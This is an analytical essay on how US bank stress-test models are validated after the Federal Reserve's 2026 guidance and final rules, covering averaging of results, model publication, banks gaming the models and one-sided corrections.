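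On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text, and so did the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists what else the agencies withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and the model-risk booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners.

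The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes its approach as risk-based. Stress-test models at a large bank should rank high in risk because they affect decisions about capital.

Both the old and the new guidance are for banks. A separate policy statement has covered the Federal Reserve's own stress-test models since 2019. In 2016, GAO had found that the Federal Reserve was not assessing the combined uncertainty of those models, although it asked banks to do so for theirs.

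### Four explanations for the lack of a standard

#### No outcome to compare

Nobody has a decisive test because the adverse scenario rarely happens. That doesn't explain why supervisors don't publish weaker tests, which the Czech and EU back-tests show are possible. A common standard could at least require a conditional back-test for ordinary years and another for 2007–2009, with errors in losses, income and risk-weighted assets shown separately.

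#### Different purposes

Supervisors also use stress tests for different purposes. The Federal Reserve sets part of each bank's capital requirement from the results. Supervisors ran the tests of 2009 to 2011 partly to calm markets. European supervisors use the results to question banks about their risks and capital plans.

Which model is better can depend on what the supervisor uses it for. Suppose three banks would end a recession with capital ratios of 9%, 7% and 5%. Model X projects 10%, 8% and 6%, and Model Y projects 5%, 7% and 9%. X ranks the banks correctly and gets the gaps between them right, so a supervisor deciding which banks to question would choose it. If the banks are the same size, Y gives the correct capital ratio for the whole system, while X overstates it by one percentage point. Neither model is accurate enough for setting each bank's capital requirement.

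Supervisors' different purposes are a good reason for them to accept different kinds of error, but can't fully explain why they share no validation standard. If purpose alone determined practice, the supervisor that ties stress-test results most directly to capital requirements would publish the most about its errors. The Federal Reserve has tied them this directly since 2020, but it still publishes its ratios without an error range.

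#### Confidential models and data

Stress tests use data on individual loans, which supervisors can't publish. The Federal Reserve also kept most details of its models secret for years so that banks could not tailor their portfolios to them. This secrecy keeps outsiders from repeating the test, but a table of average errors by loan type would reveal nothing about any borrower and very little about the equations. The American proposal has also made secrecy a weaker explanation for the lack of a shared standard, since the equations and coefficients are now public but the validation results are not.

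#### Models that keep changing

The Federal Reserve's 21 component models change often. Staff re-estimate many of them every year on new data, and the 2025 proposal would change most of the loan-loss models and introduce a new set of income models and a new method for operational losses such as fraud. In the EU, banks change their own models between tests. By the time two or three years of outcomes exist, the supervisor can say that the model that made the forecast is no longer in use.

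Changes to the models prevent a long record from building up by itself, but a supervisor can create one by saving each year's models and rerunning them later, and by running each new model on data from earlier years. A pause in model changes also helps. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve kept its models largely as they had been in 2025 while the public commented on the proposed replacements, which gives validators two consecutive sets of projections from nearly the same equations.

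None of the four explanations accounts for the absence of even a modest common standard. Incentives may be part of the reason. If a supervisor published a back-test with large errors, banks could use it in a lawsuit and critics could publicize it, while a supervisor that publishes nothing faces only general complaints about secrecy. There is no direct evidence that this is why supervisors don't publish back-tests, but it would be consistent with the Federal Reserve's failure to publish a comparison for the 2009 test after agreeing to do so.

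### The rules of September 2026

The Federal Reserve adopted two final rules on 30 September 2026. One commits it to seek public comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. The other bases each bank's stress buffer on the average of its last two test results. 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the rules are broadly the same as the 2025 proposals. Banks with large trading portfolios will also face two sets of market shocks each year, and only the set that produces the larger loss will count.

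Under the proposal, a model change is material if it would move any bank's projected common equity ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points, or would move the ratios of all tested banks by an average of at least 0.1 points in either direction. The Federal Reserve would measure each change separately. Six changes that each lowered the same bank's ratio by 0.15 points would together lower it by about 0.9 points, but none would require comment if each change's average effect across all tested banks was below 0.1 points.

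The 0.2-point threshold is also far too small to test against outcomes. In the earlier example with 30 banks and one crisis, a validator had a good chance of detecting a model's bias only if it was at least about 4 points. Commenters will therefore have to use economic reasoning and the fit to past data to argue about most changes.

#### What the Federal Reserve publishes about errors

For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve published its models' equations, variables and coefficients, along with their assumptions and limitations and the reasons for choosing them over alternatives. *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026*, the Federal Reserve's index of these documents, lists separate files on credit risk, market risk, operational risk, income and the final aggregation, but no validation report or back-test.

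In the proposal, the Board wrote that it was "not currently publishing the results of its internal model validation process" and asked about the advantages and disadvantages of publishing them. It did not propose to require publication. The final rules broadly follow the proposal, so they probably do not require it either.

A full description of a model can leave out the size of its past errors. A reader can use the coefficients to calculate the card model's projected losses at 10% unemployment. To judge that projection, the reader also needs the losses the model would have projected for 2008 and 2009, with coefficients estimated on earlier data, and the actual card losses in those years. The proposal also allows the Federal Reserve to give a bank unpublished details of its own results, such as its capital ratio in every quarter of the projection. The bank could use those figures to check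 the timing of its projected losses, but an outside validator would not have them.

### What averaging does

The Federal Reserve expects its changes to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about 50%, with no material effect on their overall level. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Let *x*ₜ be the fall in a bank's capital ratio projected in year *t*. Without averaging, the figure behind the requirement changes each year by *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁. With averaging, it changes by

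(*x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁) ÷ 2 − (*x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ₋₂) ÷ 2 = (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₂) ÷ 2.

The yearly change in a two-year average is half of *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₂. If the results scatter independently around a stable level, *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₂ is typically as large as the one-year change, *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁, so averaging halves the volatility. If every change in the results is permanent, *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₂ includes two years of accumulated changes, and averaging reduces volatility by only 29%. The official estimate is therefore about what one would expect if most of the past movement was temporary.

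Averaging two years' projections can't remove an error they share. Suppose a recession would lower a bank's capital ratio by 4.0 points, and the model projects a decline of 3.5 points one year and 2.5 the next. The average, 3.0, cancels the random errors of +0.5 and −0.5 but still understates the decline by 1 point.

If two years' forecasts share a bias *b* and have independent errors of standard deviation σ, averaging them reduces the root mean square error from √(*b*² + σ²) to √(*b*² + σ² ÷ 2). With a bias of 1 point and a σ of 0.5, the error falls from 1.12 to 1.06 points, only 5%, even though volatility halves. A shared bias is likely because most of the equations stay the same from one year to the next and rely on data from the same crisis.

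Averaging two years' results also delays the response to real changes. If a bank takes on riskier loans and its projected fall in capital ratio grows from 3 to 5 percentage points, the first averaged figure is 4. Averaging does give banks steadier requirements, which makes planning easier, and it reduces the effect of a single odd result. But a validator should ask for both yearly results, since a stable average can make a biased model look reliable.

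The averaging starts in 2028, so that every model behind the averaged results will have been open to public comment.

### The dispute over publishing models

#### The case for publication

The Board majority argues that publication makes the Federal Reserve accountable, brings in suggestions from academics and analysts, and lets banks plan their capital. Investors can also judge a bank's risks better if they know how the test treats those risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Banking groups had sued in December 2024, arguing among other things that the scenarios should go through public comment like other rules.

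Banks have reasonably complained that, until recently, they could not see how the Federal Reserve calculated the stress-test results that help determine how much capital they must hold. The associations welcomed the final rules and said public participation would make the test more accurate.

Publication can help outsiders find questionable assumptions. For example, the documents show that the adverse scenario raises unemployment by the same number of points in every state, although real recessions hit some places harder. Suppose the invented loss equation B is correct and unemployment starts at 4% in two equally large states. If both states reach 10%, the loss rate is 5.8%. If one reaches 8% and the other 12%, average unemployment is still 10% but the loss rate is 6.4%. A validator who knows about this assumption can measure its effect by running the model on 2007–2009 twice, once with each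 state's actual unemployment path and once with the national path.

The majority may get less outside scrutiny than it hoped for, though. The Federal Reserve received five comments on the scenarios, according to its *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms, confirms that the banking and business associations submitted a joint letter. The models may attract more interest because they contain much more to examine.

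#### The case against publication

Governor Michael Barr, who cast the only vote against the final rules, had set out the main objections a year earlier in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He argued that disclosure would make the test "an ossified exercise" and lead to overly optimistic projections, because modelling choices would become less conservative and banks would game the test.

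Gaming would be a problem for validation as well as for capital. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 5% in a recession, but the model projects 6% for one and 4% for the other. For a bank with equal amounts of both, the model correctly projects a 5% loss. Once the bank knows the equations, it can move to 20% of the first kind and 80% of the second. The projection falls to 4.4% while the true loss rate stays at 5%. A back-test on the old portfolio would have shown no error in the total, so a model's record from before its equations were published may overstate its accuracy afterwards. Validators can check whether banks are moving into the loans with the lowest projected losses.

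The Federal Reserve's main safeguard concerns the scenarios. It proposed starting the test from banks' accounts at the end of September instead of December, so that banks can't adjust their portfolios after seeing the proposed scenario in October. The change makes the data three months older, and it doesn't address weaknesses in the equations, which can last for years.

In warning about ossification, Barr pointed to early 2026, when the Board left banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered the comments on its models. He dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), describing the buffers as "outdated". The freeze supports his warning, but it happened while the Board was putting all its models out for comment at once, which it won't need to do every year.

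The published model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is a precedent, since its coefficients stayed the same until the companies failed. The proposed American rules avoid part of this problem because re-estimating a model on new data would not count as a model change, so the Federal Reserve could update its coefficients at once. Adding a missing variable or replacing a method could still require it to seek comment first. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve adjusted its commercial property model in the middle of a test because hotel vacancy rates were far beyond anything in the data. Under the proposal, it would have to seek comment before making such a correction if the change moved even one bank's ratio by 0.2 points.

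#### Corrections in one direction

Comments from banks are also a weak check because banks have more reason to report errors that raise their requirements than errors that lower them. Morgan Stanley asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider its buffer in 2025. The Federal Reserve recalculated the buffer and then, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), made changes consistent with that recalculation to two models for the 2026 test. One change lowered the assumed losses on certain loans held at market value, based on how much lenders had recovered in the past.

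That correction may well be right, and it is based on evidence from outcomes, which a validator would want. The concern is that nobody requests corrections to errors that understate the fall in capital. Suppose a test has ten errors of 0.1 points each, five that overstate the fall and five that understate it, so that they cancel out. If banks' objections remove three of the overstatements, each correction makes its model more accurate, but the test as a whole becomes 0.3 points too optimistic.

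The associations' requests partly fit this pattern. SIFMA's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency* recommends recognising hedges and avoiding double counting, which would usually lower projected losses, and using finer loan categories, which could raise or lower them. An independent validation group should therefore look hardest for errors that understate losses, because no bank will complain about them.

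The proposed model changes also go in the direction Barr feared. Together with the revised market shocks, they would have raised the banks' combined projected ratio by an average of 0.29 points in the 2024 and 2025 tests, equal to a cut of about 2.2% in required capital. This doesn't show whether the projections would be too optimistic, since the old models may have been too harsh. Running the old and new models on the same past years and publishing both sets of errors would provide much better evidence.

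### Should stress tests set capital requirements?

Some critics would stop using the results to set capital, which would avoid much of this dispute. 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, regards the test as an increasingly empty exercise. Appel would keep it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses, challenging banks' assumptions and making banks fix problems. Barr has also suggested separating the test from capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*.

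If stress-test results prompted discussion instead of setting capital requirements, there would be less incentive to game the models or sue over them. Supervisors could also run several unusual scenarios, and an error of half a point would matter less. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a related objection to steadier buffers, quoted by Banking Dive: "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide."

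The Bank Policy Institute, one of the groups that sued, answered that Barr's approach would abandon the move towards transparency and conflict with the law and with commitments the Board had made in court. Banks would also still need a capital requirement, and whatever replaced the test would rest on other estimates, such as risk weights, which proved a poor guide in Europe in 2011. A flexible tool would still need validation, because a supervisor who tells a bank that its property loans are dangerous needs some reason to trust the model behind the warning.

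In *No Stress* (2015), a critique of the Bank of England's 2014 test, Durham University economist Kevin Dowd argues that such tests are worse than useless because they make weak banks look strong. Dowd's objections include the test's low pass mark, its single adverse scenario, and its use of capital ratios based on risk weights instead of total assets.

Iceland's banks collapsed and Dexia was rescued soon after they had passed official tests, which supports part of this argument. But Dowd's general conclusion is too strong. A test can mislead people about whether banks are safe and still contain useful information about their losses. The EU's 2014 projections helped predict which banks would lose more, and the 2009 American test led banks to raise capital they needed.

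Most validators study errors in loss models, but Dowd's criticism is largely about a low pass mark and a misleading measure of capital, which even a perfect loss model would not fix. If a supervisor published excellent back-tests of every loss equation, that would answer Barr's worry about optimistic projections but hardly any of Dowd's objections.
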